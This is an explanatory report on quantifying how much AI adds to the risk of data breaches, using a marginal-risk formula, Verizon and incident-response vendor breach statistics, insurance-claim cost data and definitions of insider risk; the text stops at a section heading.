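# Measuring how much AI adds to the risk of data breaches from insiders, stolen credentials and other existing causes

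## What marginal risk means and how it can be calculated

Marginal risk is the expected harm when a given AI capability is available, minus the expected harm without it, which is the baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review of general-purpose AI, similarly defines it as the increase in risk that a model causes beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Risk here combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

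In computer security the baseline is large. Criminals were breaking into organisations long before language models (the AI behind chatbots and coding assistants) existed, and much of what they did was simple. A count of attacks that involved AI is therefore a poor measure of what AI added, since some of those attackers would have got in without it. The count can also miss attacks in which AI did help, because a password stolen with an AI-written phishing email is the same as one stolen with an email written by a person, and investigators may never learn that AI was used.

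### One company, four ways in

A hypothetical mid-sized insurer has a few hundred staff and a database of valuable customer files. One of its servers runs software with a known flaw, and nobody has installed the vendor's fix. Someone is selling an accounts clerk's password on a criminal forum. A contractor has copied the customer database to a cloud store and forgotten to require a login. A claims handler, who opens customer files all day for work, is about to leave for a competitor.

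In security terms, using the software flaw to gain access is exploitation, and using the clerk's password is credential abuse. The clerk may have lost the password to phishing, in which a deceptive message tricks someone into giving up such secrets. The open cloud store is a misconfiguration. The claims handler is an insider, someone with legitimate access who causes a breach by intent or by mistake. If he copies the files on purpose, he commits privilege misuse. The initial access vector is the first route in the sequence that investigators find. An attacker who only knocks the server offline has caused an incident, which is an event that compromises an information asset. An incident becomes a breach when data is confirmed to have been disclosed to someone with no right to it.

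A capable AI model could add a lot to the risk for the server, because someone has to turn the vendor's notice into working attack code, and AI may shorten that skilled work. If working code is already online, there is little left to shorten. The clerk's password works as it is, so AI matters earlier, in the phishing that obtained it. Ordinary scanning software can find the open data store, so AI might help only afterwards, with sorting the stolen data. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) lists that use among real cases that Google's Threat Intelligence Group catalogued, along with research on published flaws and more persuasive fraud emails. The claims handler needs no help copying files he opens every day, but a careless colleague might paste the same files into an outside chatbot and disclose them without any attacker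 being involved.

So the insurer has several answers, and any single figure for what AI adds has to be a sum over them.

### The stages of an attack

Attackers often have more steps to take after they get into a system. The usual vocabulary for describing an attack's steps is MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It lists tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each point, and groups under each tactic the techniques, or specific methods, for achieving it. For example, "initial access" is a tactic, and sending an email with a malicious attachment is one technique for achieving it.

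A thief who bought the clerk's password might use several of the catalogue's tactics. He chooses whom to target (reconnaissance), logs in with the password (initial access), looks around the network (discovery), obtains administrator rights (privilege escalation), moves to the machine that holds the database (lateral movement), gathers the files (collection) and copies them out (exfiltration). Other tactics cover running malicious code, keeping a foothold, hiding, disabling defences, stealing more passwords and controlling the compromised machines remotely. The last tactic, impact, covers damage such as that done by ransomware, which locks the victim's files until someone pays. The October 2026 version has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026). Older papers refer to 14 tactics because the maintainers split one of them, Defense Evasion,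 in two in April, according to that month's *Updates* (2026). Some researchers prefer the defence company Lockheed Martin's Cyberattack Chain, which has seven stages and less detail.

Real attackers skip tactics, repeat them and use them out of order. For example, someone who finds the insurer's open data store goes almost straight to copying the data. The number of steps affects the estimate because AI can help at fewer points in a two-step attack than in a ten-step one.

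### The formula

The calculation itself is a subtraction:

marginal risk = R(with AI) − R(without AI)

where R is the expected harm in a year:

R = sum over attack types of (number of actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × harm per success)

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses these four factors. It estimates actors and attempts separately because AI can both draw new people into attacks and let each attacker strike more often. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) combines the two into a single volume of attacks, then does the same subtraction for each route and adds up the results.

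The factors fit deliberate attacks best. They can also be applied, if awkwardly, to the forgetful contractor, where "actors" means everyone who can set up a data store and "attempts" means each time they do so. R(with AI) should also include the effect of the AI that defenders use. If AI finds and fixes flaws faster than it helps anyone exploit them, the marginal risk for that route is negative.

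Some invented numbers show how the factors behave. Suppose 100 criminals each attack 20 insurers a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. That makes 2,000 attempts, 40 breaches and $20 million of expected harm. Now suppose AI raises each factor by a quarter, an improvement that might look unremarkable in any single study:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
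|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 125 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 20 | 25 |
| Probability of success | 2% | 2.5% |
| Harm per success | $500,000 | $625,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $20 million | $48.8 million |

Harm has risen by 144 per cent, and the marginal risk is $28.8 million. Each of the four changes alone would have added $5 million, so adding up the separate effects gives $20 million, which understates the marginal risk by almost a third.

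Uplift is an attacker's improvement due to AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, divide it according to the terms of the formula. Their "efficacy uplift" is the ratio of the probability of success with AI to the probability without it, here 1.25. Their "volume uplift" is the same ratio for actors times attempts, here about 1.56. An experiment that measures only efficacy uplift can miss most of AI's effect.

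Multiplying the factors can mislead because they are averages and can change together. For example, the newcomers whom AI draws into crime may be less skilled than existing attackers, so the number of attackers would rise while their average success rate fell. Calculating the risk separately for each class of attacker avoids this problem.

### Bottlenecks

When an attack has several steps that must all work, the analyst estimates the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones succeeded, and multiplies these probabilities to get the attack's probability of success. Suppose a phishing attack on the insurer has three steps: an employee types her password into a fake page (90 per cent), the attacker gets past the second login check on her phone (2 per cent), and he copies the files before anyone notices (80 per cent). The attack then has a 1.44 per cent chance of success.

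An AI that writes flawless emails and raises the first step's chance of success to 100 per cent brings the whole attack's chance of success to 1.6 per cent. If the AI instead raises the chance of passing the second step, the phone check, from 2 to 10 per cent, the whole attack's chance rises to 7.2 per cent. While the chance of passing the phone check stays at 2 per cent, no improvement to the other steps can raise the whole attack's chance above 2 per cent.

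If an estimate simply multiplies together each step's probability of success, doubling any one of them doubles the result, even if that step is not the bottleneck. But the probability cannot double at a step that already succeeds more than half the time, which limits how much AI can add there. Murray and colleagues use this to save work in their cyber paper by not asking experts about AI's effect on any step that already succeeds at least 85 per cent of the time. Raising such a step to 100 per cent would increase the total by no more than 18 per cent.

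The hours spent on each step of an attack add up, whereas the steps' probabilities of success multiply. If writing the emails takes an attacker one hour and everything else takes 39, an AI that writes them ten times faster cuts the total from 40 hours to 39.1, which lets him mount about 2 per cent more attacks in the same time. This is probably the most common reason a large gain on one task makes almost no difference overall.

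Rodriguez and colleagues define a bottleneck as a stage where the attacker faces significant hurdles and the defender has a better chance of disrupting the attack. They identify bottlenecks by assessing how much time, effort and specialised knowledge each stage takes a human attacker, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. Bottlenecks also make the effect of AI uneven over time. Models may improve for years at steps that were never the obstacle, with little effect on breaches, until one version gets past the hard step and the earlier improvements also begin to add to the risk.

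When an attacker can try two independent routes, the chance of getting in by at least one is one minus the chance that both fail. Anterola and colleagues treat initial access this way. Suppose a thief tries both a stolen password, which works 30 per cent of the time, and an unpatched server, which works 10 per cent of the time. His chance of getting in is 37 per cent. If AI doubles his chance at the server, the total rises to 44 per cent. But if the password already worked 90 per cent of the time, the same doubling raises the total only from 91 to 92 per cent. AI adds least to the risk where attackers were already likely to get in. Some AI-assisted breaches replace ones that would have happened by another route, which is called substitution.

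### Without what?

"Without AI" sounds like a fixed point, but the analyst has to choose it. The chosen world is the comparator, and three are in common use. Suppose that with a new model on the market the expected yearly harm to insurers is $28 million (again an invented figure):

| Comparator | Harm without the new model | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, estimated from records that predate useful AI | $10 million | $18 million |
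| Today's search engines and ordinary hacking tools | $14 million | $14 million |
| AI models already available | $27 million | $1 million |

The model is the same in every row. If one person calls it dangerous and another calls it harmless, they may agree on every fact and only be reading different rows.

The no-AI comparator is suited to measuring how AI as a whole has changed the risk. Murray and colleagues used it in their cyber models, where baseline attackers either have no AI or get no noticeable help from it. They drew their figures mostly from the two or three years before attackers widely adopted AI. This kind of baseline gets harder to justify each year, because defences, criminal markets and ordinary software have since changed for reasons unrelated to AI.

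For a single task, the natural baseline is what someone could do with a search engine and ordinary tools. A model that explains how to attack a known flaw adds little risk if the first page of search results gives the same explanation, and free toolkits for finding and exploiting flaws existed before language models. Using this baseline avoids counting everything a model can produce as added risk.

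A developer deciding whether to release one more model usually wants the comparison in the last row. For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) compares a release with existing tools and with proprietary models, and treats the added risk as minimal if the release only replicates what is already cheap and accessible. But nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so it becomes part of what later models are compared with. If ten releases each add 5 per cent to the risk left by the one before, the total risk rises by 63 per cent, even though no single increase looks alarming. This is one objection to using marginal risk as a rule for approving releases.

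Many published claims leave out the comparator. When Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber-risk thresholds of three leading developers, only Google DeepMind's included one ("without generative AI"). OpenAI's two thresholds described what a model can do, and the Anthropic policy they examined had no cyber threshold.

### Six steps for checking a claim

The best-known attempt to impose some order on such claims is a paper about open models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed that any analysis of misuse should go through six steps:

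1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how.
2. Describe the existing risk, before open models enter the picture.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Give evidence of marginal risk, against the status quo or another stated comparator.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk, including with AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

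The first step in applying the formula is to choose the attack type and the actors. The second and third steps establish R(without AI), and the fourth subtracts it from R(with AI). The fifth corrects R(with AI) for defenders' reactions, which a simple before-and-after comparison leaves out.

Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven studies from the time against the list, one for each kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. Two of the seven bear directly on breaches. Julian Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to one person, clearly specified its threat as low-skilled criminals who use a language model to write the messages. It said little about how well email services and operating systems already block such messages, and nothing about whether open models could get past those defenses. A 2023 report by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, which covered cyberattacks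 among several other risks, scored worse. It described malware in broad terms without naming clear attackers, did not say how common such attacks already were, and made no comparison with web search or closed models. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but it cannot establish on its own that the risk has increased.

Kapoor and colleagues also worked through one cyber case themselves, the use of AI to find software flaws automatically, and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. Attackers had long had automated tools for this, and the researchers knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded at it with an open model. Closed models offered much the same help. When given code with a recently reported flaw, both ChatGPT and the open model Llama 2 found it. Defenders could also run the same tools to find flaws before attackers did.

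That verdict, now out of date, rested on the stated assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. Models have since improved greatly. Anterola and colleagues collect results from a simulated attack on a corporate network that takes 32 steps to complete. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o averaged fewer than two steps and never finished in ten attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, finished in six out of ten. GPT-4o had a tenth of the computing budget, but the measured gains from a tenfold increase are at most 59 per cent, far too small to explain the difference. The test measures capability on a simulated network, not marginal risk to a defended company, but a "low" verdict can no longer rest on what the models of early 2024 could do.

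The criticism of the methods has held up better than the conclusion. More than two years later, Tse and colleagues still found that most evaluations don't compare models with existing tools and AI.

### Which evidence informs which factor

No single kind of study measures all four factors. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues consider the most comprehensive evidence to be trials of people with and without AI, together with expert attempts to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. But such work is expensive and soon out of date, and they found too few reports of incidents involving AI for statistical analysis. They therefore rely mainly on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and ask experts to translate the scores into real-world probabilities.

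| Evidence | What it informs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Breach records | Successful attacks by route, in the baseline | How many attempts failed |
| Insider cases and cost surveys | Harm per success; how insiders act | Cases that nobody discovered or disclosed |
| Trials of people with and without AI | Probability of success at a step; time per attempt | Whether that step was the bottleneck |
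| Tests of AI systems alone | Probability of success over a step or a whole chain; cost per attempt | How real defenders would respond |
| Records of attackers using AI | Which actors use AI, and at which stages | What they would have done without it |
| Breach statistics over time | Change in total risk | How much of the change is due to AI |
| Risk models and expert estimates | All four factors, including those without data | Whether the judgements are right |

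Breach records show only the product of the number of actors, the number of attempts each makes and the probability that an attempt succeeds. Forty breaches could come from 2,000 attempts at 2 per cent or from 400 at 10 per cent, and AI might change the two cases very differently. Laboratory work can measure the probability of a step fairly well. The number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes are much harder to estimate, since criminals don't disclose either. For their cyber paper, Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts how AI would change each factor, and the answers varied far more for quantities of this kind than for probabilities. Yet in the formula, doubling the number of attackers or the number of attempts each makes raises the total as much as doubling the success rate.

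## Breach records: how organisations are breached

Baselines usually start from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the nineteenth in a yearly series from the American telecommunications company. It appeared in May 2026 and includes cases from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. Of the more than 31,000 incidents it covers, over 22,000 were breaches, at organisations in 145 countries.

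Verizon's own investigators handled only some of these. Most of the data comes from almost a hundred contributors, including incident-response firms (which companies call in after a break-in), police forces and cyber insurers. Contributors record cases in different ways, so the analysts convert them all to one coding scheme called VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing. Each case gets codes for who acted, what they did, which asset they affected and what happened to it. The actions fall into seven categories: hacking, malware, social (deceiving people), misuse, error, physical and environmental. If a criminal phishes for a password, logs in with it and installs ransomware, the case counts under social, hacking and malware, so the percentages for the categories often add up to more than 100.

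The Verizon team calls this a sample of convenience. A breach enters the data only if someone noticed it and a contributor learned enough about it to code it. Publicly disclosed breaches are more likely to be included, so ransomware, present in 48 per cent of this year's breaches, may be over-represented because cases are easy to find. The team also collected data in bulk this year from public extortion and espionage campaigns, which partly explains the record total. The growth in the total is therefore not evidence that breaches became more common. The stated margin of error for breaches, at most 0.9 percentage points, covers only random sampling error. It probably does not account for one criminal group using a single flaw against several hundred companies in a month, which can add several hundred exploitation breaches to the data.

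### The first step, and the breaches without one

For each breach, the analysts look for the earliest action they can identify. Exploitation of a software flaw came first in 31 per cent of cases, phishing in 16 per cent, credential abuse in 13 per cent and pretexting in 6 per cent. Pretexting is deception in a live exchange, which phishing does not require. For example, a caller might pose as an employee and persuade the help desk to reset that employee's password.

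These are percentages of about 20,000 breaches, not 22,000, because the chart they come from, probably the most quoted one in the field, leaves out every breach due to error or misuse. That makes sense for studying how outsiders get in, but it excludes two of the hypothetical insurer's four problems: the contractor's open data store and the claims handler who copies files before leaving his job.

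Putting them back takes some arithmetic. Verizon counted 1,750 breaches in its error pattern and 766 in its privilege misuse pattern, out of 22,624. Rescaling the first-step shares to fit gives roughly this:

| How the breach began | Share, leaving out error and misuse | Approximate share of all breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 31% | 28% |
| Phishing | 16% | 14% |
| Credential abuse | 13% | 12% |
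| Pretexting | 6% | 5% |
| Something else, or unidentified | 34% | 30% |
| Staff error, including misconfiguration | left out | 8% |
| Privilege misuse | left out | 3% |

The right-hand column is calculated as if no breach belongs in two rows, which is probably not quite true. The fifth row is the main concern, because nearly a third of breaches began in a way that none of the four named categories covers, and an estimate built route by route has to account for them.

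Credential abuse was the first step in 13 per cent of breaches. The figure would have been 16 per cent under the previous year's definitions, but the analysts have now begun to track pretexting as a first step, and some cases that used to count as credential abuse moved there. Credential abuse occurred at some point in 39 per cent of breaches, more than any other technique on the first-step list, and about two thirds of those breaches started with something else. Attackers mostly exploit flaws to get in. Exploitation was the first step in 31 per cent of breaches and occurred at some point in 32 per cent.

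The right figure depends on what the AI does. A model that writes better phishing emails affects the first step of a breach. A model that searches a compromised network for passwords and tries them on other machines affects the 39 per cent of breaches, so an analyst who used 13 per cent would understate its effect by a factor of three.

The mix also varies by industry. Verizon found that exploitation was the first step in 38 per cent of breaches in manufacturing but 20 per cent in healthcare. In finance and insurance, the figures were 22 per cent for exploitation, 20 per cent for phishing and 15 per cent for credential abuse. The hypothetical insurer would have a better starting point in these industry figures than in the global ones, though the industry figures are based on only 1,300 breaches.

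### Where misconfiguration went

In Verizon's scheme, a misconfiguration breach occurs when someone puts a data store on the internet without proper access controls. It belongs to the error pattern, along with misdelivery (sending data to the wrong person), lost devices and documents, and publishing private data on a public server by mistake. Misdelivery and misconfiguration are the main kinds. Even if every one of the 1,750 error breaches were a misconfiguration, they would make up only 7.7 per cent of all breaches. (Verizon's text puts the pattern at "nearly 9%", which does not match its own counts.)

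This count could be too high or too low. Security researchers find most of the exposed stores and try to notify the owners, but nobody knows how often someone less scrupulous had already found and copied the data. Some of the recorded breaches may therefore have done no harm, and the count leaves out open stores that no researcher found.

Misconfiguration also contributes to breaches that are recorded under another cause. If a thief logs in with a stolen password because an administrator never switched on multifactor authentication (a second login check, such as a code on a phone), the first step is credential abuse. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), which draws on cases handled by the security company's response team, Unit 42, reports that misconfigurations or lapses in security coverage played a material role in over 90 per cent of incidents. Misconfiguration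 is therefore the main cause of under 8 per cent of breaches but a contributing factor in nearly all of them. A factor that common hardly distinguishes one breach from another, so it would be a mistake to put 90 per cent into the formula as a route.

Data on how long such weaknesses stay open are more useful for the formula. Verizon had data from inside the cloud accounts of third parties, the suppliers that other organisations depend on. Where multifactor authentication was missing or badly set up, owners fixed half of the cases in about a month, but roughly 32 per cent stayed open, and only 23 per cent of the organisations fixed all of theirs. Owners took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions, though that figure is based on only 354 exposures, compared with 7,513 for multifactor authentication.

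In a separate snapshot, 37 per cent of organisations had at least one administrator account without multifactor authentication at a cloud infrastructure provider. The figure was 14 per cent for Snowflake, a data platform whose customers had recently suffered a well-publicised wave of thefts. Verizon's analysts take the difference as a sign that most Snowflake customers learned from the thefts.

These figures measure how many weaknesses attackers could use and how long they last, not how many breaches occur. They suggest where AI could add risk. If a weak password stays in place for eight months, an attacker with ordinary scanning software has plenty of time to find it, so an AI that finds it in a day instead of a week changes little. Speed helps attackers more with software flaws, which organisations fix sooner. Organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch flaws on the US government's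 list of known exploited flaws, but they had fully patched only 26 per cent of the listed flaws that scanners found on their systems.

### Why the incident-response firms disagree

Other companies publish their own breakdowns, and the headline figures seem to contradict one another on whether the main problem is unpatched software or passwords. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's incident-response business, puts exploits first at 32 per cent and stolen credentials at only 9 per cent. Palo Alto Networks reports that identity-based techniques accounted for 65 per cent of initial access in more than 750 cases. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) lists valid accounts without multifactor authentication as the largest category, at 43.9 per cent of the security company's response cases.

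Much of the disagreement disappears once the categories match. Palo Alto Networks' press release, *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026), makes clear that "identity-based" includes social engineering as well as misuse of credentials, and gives 22 per cent for software vulnerabilities. The other companies' figures can be regrouped in the same way, by adding phishing, pretexting and password guessing to stolen credentials wherever they are listed:

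| Records | Exploitation | Credentials and deception together |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon, without error and misuse | 31% | 35% |
| Mandiant, all cases | 32% | 26% |
| Mandiant, cloud cases | 6% | 54% |
| Palo Alto Networks | 22% | 65% |
| Rapid7 | 25% | 55% |

Excluding the cloud row, exploitation now ranges from 22 to 32 per cent, which is decent agreement for this field. The second column still ranges from 26 to 65 per cent.

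Definitions explain part of that. Mandiant's "prior compromise" category (10 per cent) covers cases in which one criminal group takes over a foothold from another. Some of those footholds must have begun with a stolen password or a deceptive message, but Mandiant does not count the first group's method. The same goes for third-party compromise (5 per cent). Mandiant's "stolen credentials" are typically cases where the first sign of trouble is a login with a valid password. If investigators find that the attacker phoned an employee to get the password, the case counts as voice phishing, which came second overall at 11 per cent. Rapid7's main category describes a missing defence rather than the attacker's method, so it could include bought, guessed or phished passwords.

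Mandiant also calculates its shares only from investigations in which it could identify the first step. This qualification is often omitted, as in the announcement of the report (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*), which describes the 32 per cent as a share of "intrusions". The missing cases are unlikely to be a random sample. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that intruders using BRICKSTORM, a stealthy espionage tool, stayed for an average of 393 days. Companies commonly keep their logs for 90 days, so the evidence of how such intruders got in may no longer exist.

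The clients differ too. Palo Alto Networks' responders worked with large organisations whose own security teams had asked for outside help. Mandiant counts what it regards as targeted attacks, and even among its own cases the share of exploits was 28 per cent in the Americas and 51 per cent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The biggest gap is between Mandiant's cloud cases and the rest. Exploits fall from 32 to 6 per cent in the cloud and stolen credentials rise from 9 to 16 per cent, probably because the cloud provider patches most of the software while the customer manages the logins. The 32 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide for a company that keeps its customer database in a cloud service.

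The vendors also have a commercial interest in what they report. Rapid7 sells managed detection and response and exposure management, and its report presents both as the answer to the trends it describes. Palo Alto Networks recommends tighter identity management and automated security operations, and sells products for both. There is no particular reason to doubt the counts, but a commercial interest would show in what the vendors choose to count and what they call it. A category named after a missing product feature is a fair example. Verizon also sells security services, but it is the better default source because its wide range of contributors makes it less dependent on any one firm's clients.

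As of February 2026, the US government's list contained 1,526 flaws, and a research partner of Verizon detected exploitation of 991 of them over the previous twelve months. Attackers targeted nearly half of those 991 on an average of 96 per cent of days, and four fifths of that group were registered before 2024. Working attack code for these flaws must already be in circulation, so AI can add little by helping to write it. In Mandiant's investigations, however, the three most exploited flaws were zero-days, which attackers use before the vendor has a fix, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. Verizon's partner detected attempts, whether or not they succeeded, while Mandiant investigated successful break-ins. If both are right, most attempts target old flaws but many of the serious breaches come from new ones, where AI's help with finding flaws and writing exploits would matter.

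### From shares to rates

Even perfectly accurate shares of breaches would not measure how likely a breach is. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to the Verizon report, calls confusing the two a common mistake. Ransomware appeared in 48 per cent of breaches, but that figure covers only organisations that suffered a breach, noticed it and ended up in the data. It is not an organisation's chance of a ransomware attack.

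Shares can also mislead readers about how AI changes the number of breaches. Suppose a group of companies has 100 breaches a year, split as in Verizon's chart, and AI doubles the number due to exploitation without affecting the rest. The total rises to 131, of which 62 are due to exploitation. Exploitation's share rises by only about half, from 31 to 47 per cent, and phishing's share falls from 16 to 12 per cent although the number of phishing breaches is the same. If AI doubled the number of breaches by every route, the shares would not change.

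Estimating marginal risk requires the number of breaches per organisation per year, so the data must include organisations that were not breached. None of the incident collections above includes them. General business surveys, such as the British government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey, do, but that survey counts attacks as well as breaches, including phishing emails that nobody fell for. Its headline percentage is therefore far too high to use as the probability of a breach in the sense of confirmed disclosure. It also leaves out incidents that respondents didn't notice. Insurers can divide the year's claims by the number of policies, which gives a figure closer to the rate the formula requires. But some claims are for outages or fraudulent payments in which no data was disclosed, and companies that buy cyber insurance may be better defended than others, or may buy it because they face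 a higher risk.

The annual probability of a breach is therefore best treated as an assumption and stated every time. If it were 5 per cent, for example, the approximate shares of all breaches in the first table would imply that a company faces about a 1.4 per cent chance each year of a breach that begins with exploitation, 0.7 per cent for phishing, 0.6 per cent for credential abuse and 0.4 per cent for staff error. If it were 2.5 per cent, these figures would halve, and so would any marginal risk calculated as a percentage increase on them.

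Martin-Vegue advises treating the published pattern as a starting point and adjusting it up or down on local evidence. The best evidence is the organisation's own history, followed by what hired testers find when they try to break in. His example is a hospital that has multifactor authentication on its email but not on its remote-access system. Phishers have succeeded against it twice in eighteen months, and 28 per cent of staff click on simulated phishing emails. The hospital should assume a higher risk than the sector's, at least until it has dealt with these weaknesses. He gives no formula for how much higher, so the adjustment is a matter of judgement.

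### What a breach costs

For the last factor, harm per success, there is now much better evidence than there used to be. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) analyses 69,683 American cyber-insurance claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025, supplied by CyberAcuView, a data organisation that large insurers founded. About 38,000 of them had recorded losses. Among those, the loss distribution is extremely lopsided:

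| Companies | Median loss | Exceeded in 2.5% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| All | $83,000 | $5 million |
| Revenue under $25 million | $38,000 | about $1 million |
| Revenue of $25 million to $250 million | $96,000 | not stated |
| Revenue over $250 million | $283,000 | $22 million |

One claim in ten exceeded $920,000. The formula needs the average loss, not the median, but Verizon's team deliberately withheld the average, saying only that it has seven figures. Risk analysts often assume that losses follow a lognormal curve, meaning that the logarithms of the losses form a bell curve. Fitting such a curve to the median and either of the two upper marks gives an average of only $0.5 million to $0.7 million. The real average is at least $1 million, so the largest losses must be bigger than the curve predicts. Some of these losses came from software supply-chain incidents, which made up 2 per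 cent of claims. The top 2.5 per cent of those supply-chain claims exceeded $100 million each.

The study describes its figures as a floor because they cover only insured losses plus the deductible. They leave out damage to reputation, uninsured costs and anything above the policy limits. But they also leave out the 45 per cent of claims with no recorded payout, where the loss was smaller than the deductible, and this raises the typical loss. Calculating an expected annual loss from these figures therefore requires the annual probability of a paid claim, which is lower than the probability of an incident.

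The best-known cost figure comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), which puts the global average at $4.99 million, a record and 12 per cent more than the year before. That is 60 times the median insurance claim and close to the top 2.5 per cent of the claims. According to IBM, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The study counts lost business, which insurers often do not pay for, and its participants are probably larger than the typical policyholder. Since every participant had been breached, the study cannot show how likely a breach is either. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* (2026) reports that, in the same study, breaches of data on a company's own premises averaged $4.56 million and those in the public cloud $5.38 million.

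Each percentage point of annual breach probability adds about $50,000 to the expected annual loss using IBM's average, but only $10,000 using Verizon's lower bound of $1 million. For a company like the hypothetical insurer, the claims data seem the better guide because they come from thousands of ordinary companies and show how much losses vary. The IBM figure may be more accurate for a large multinational.

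### The records already contain AI

All of this describes 2025, when criminals were already using AI. Sources disagree about how much it mattered. Kutscher, who heads Mandiant's consulting business, wrote that the company does not regard 2025 as the year AI directly caused breaches, and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and systemic failures. Palo Alto Networks saw attackers move that year from experimenting with AI to using it routinely. IBM classed one in four malicious breaches as AI-enabled, a 56 per cent increase on the previous year, and put their average cost at $6 million.

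These statements are compatible, because an attack can use AI without AI being the reason it succeeded. For the same reason, IBM's figure of an extra million dollars per breach does not measure the cost that AI adds, since criminals who use deepfakes may pick richer victims.

Whether this contaminates the baseline depends on what is being compared. Records from 2025 are close to the right baseline for judging what a model released in late 2026 adds to the AI that attackers already had, because they include the effect of earlier models. But they end in October 2025, before the much stronger models of 2026, and in spring 2026 Verizon's team already saw signs that AI-assisted discovery of software flaws was having a growing effect. Measuring what AI as a whole has added is harder, because we can no longer observe how often breaches happen when attackers have no AI.

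One option is to use an earlier year as the baseline, as Murray and colleagues did, but unrelated changes since then can badly distort the comparison. Between 2019 and 2024, the median insurance claim in Verizon's study rose by 80 per cent, from about $60,000 to $110,000, while inflation was about 23 per cent. Using 2019 as the baseline would attribute all of that growth to AI. Changes in how breaches are categorised also distort the comparison. In one small example, credential abuse lost three points to a new category in a single edition.

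The alternative is to start from 2025 and take the AI out. If *f* is the share of recorded breaches in which attackers used AI, and *s* is the share of those that would have happened anyway (substitution), then

baseline = recorded breaches × (1 − *f* × (1 − *s*))

If *f* is IBM's figure of one in four, and four fifths of the AI-assisted breaches would have happened anyway, the baseline is 95 per cent of the recorded number. If none of them would have happened anyway, the baseline is 75 per cent. Even in that extreme case, AI would have raised the number of malicious breaches by only a third. Mandiant's view implies that *s* is close to one and that the baseline is close to the recorded figures.

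The real range is wider. Investigators miss some uses of AI, so *f* may be well above a quarter. The formula also ignores breaches that defenders used AI to prevent. These never enter the records, but including them would raise the no-AI baseline, possibly above the recorded number of breaches. The formula covers the number of breaches and not their cost. IBM credits extensive use of AI and automation with savings of $1.93 million, though organisations that can afford it probably have better security in other ways too.

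The correction should also vary by route. IBM's AI-enabled cases were mostly deepfake impersonations and malware, which suggests that most of the correction should apply to pretexting and the stages after entry. The recorded levels for misdelivered documents and open data stores probably need almost no change.

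## Insider cases and cost surveys

Estimates of how many breaches involve insiders range from about 1 per cent to nearly half, depending mainly on who counts as one. At the hypothetical insurer, four people could be counted as insiders. A clerk emails a customer's file to the wrong address. A manager breaks the rules by sending client records to her private account so that she can work from home. The claims handler copies the customer database for his next employer. A thief who has never worked there logs in with a password he bought.

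AI could affect all four cases. It gives the clerk and the manager a new place to put data that should stay inside the company. The claims handler already has access, so AI can only help him find more, copy faster or hide better. The thief is an outsider, so any help he gets from AI should be counted under phishing and credential abuse.

### How the definition changes the number

Verizon found internal actors in 12 per cent of breaches, down from 18 per cent the year before. Most of these people made mistakes, and errors such as misconfiguration led to more than twice as many breaches as privilege misuse. Even among misuse breaches, the most common motive was convenience (60 per cent), followed by money (33 per cent), espionage (4 per cent) and grudges (4 per cent). If those percentages hold for all 766 misuse breaches, about 300 had some motive other than convenience, or 1.4 per cent of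 all breaches.

Adding outsiders who use stolen credentials has the opposite effect. The 39 per cent figure for credential abuse at any stage falls to about 35 per cent when the total includes error and misuse breaches.

| Who counts as an insider | Share of Verizon's breaches |
|---|---|
| Staff who misuse access for money, revenge or another motive besides convenience | about 1.4% |
| All staff who deliberately misuse access | 3.4% |
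| All staff, including those who make mistakes | 12% |
| All staff, plus outsiders using stolen credentials | about 47% |

An analyst who adds up risk route by route should avoid the last definition, because it would count the same breaches twice, once as credential abuse and once as insider risk. Under the first definition, a company with a 5 per cent chance of a breach each year, the figure assumed earlier, has about a 0.07 per cent chance of a malicious insider breach, or one in 1,500.

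People who have just lost their jobs are harder to classify. Verizon's coding scheme treats former employees as external actors, but researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who keep a large collection of insider cases, count as an insider anyone who has or had authorised access. Someone who deletes a database ten minutes after being dismissed could therefore be an outsider in Verizon's data and an insider in Carnegie Mellon's.

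Verizon has less data on insiders' roles. Ordinary users made up 75 per cent of the internal actors whose role was known, and system administrators 19 per cent. For privilege misuse alone, the share of ordinary users was 54 per cent, but that figure is based on 89 cases, so the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

### The $19.5 million survey

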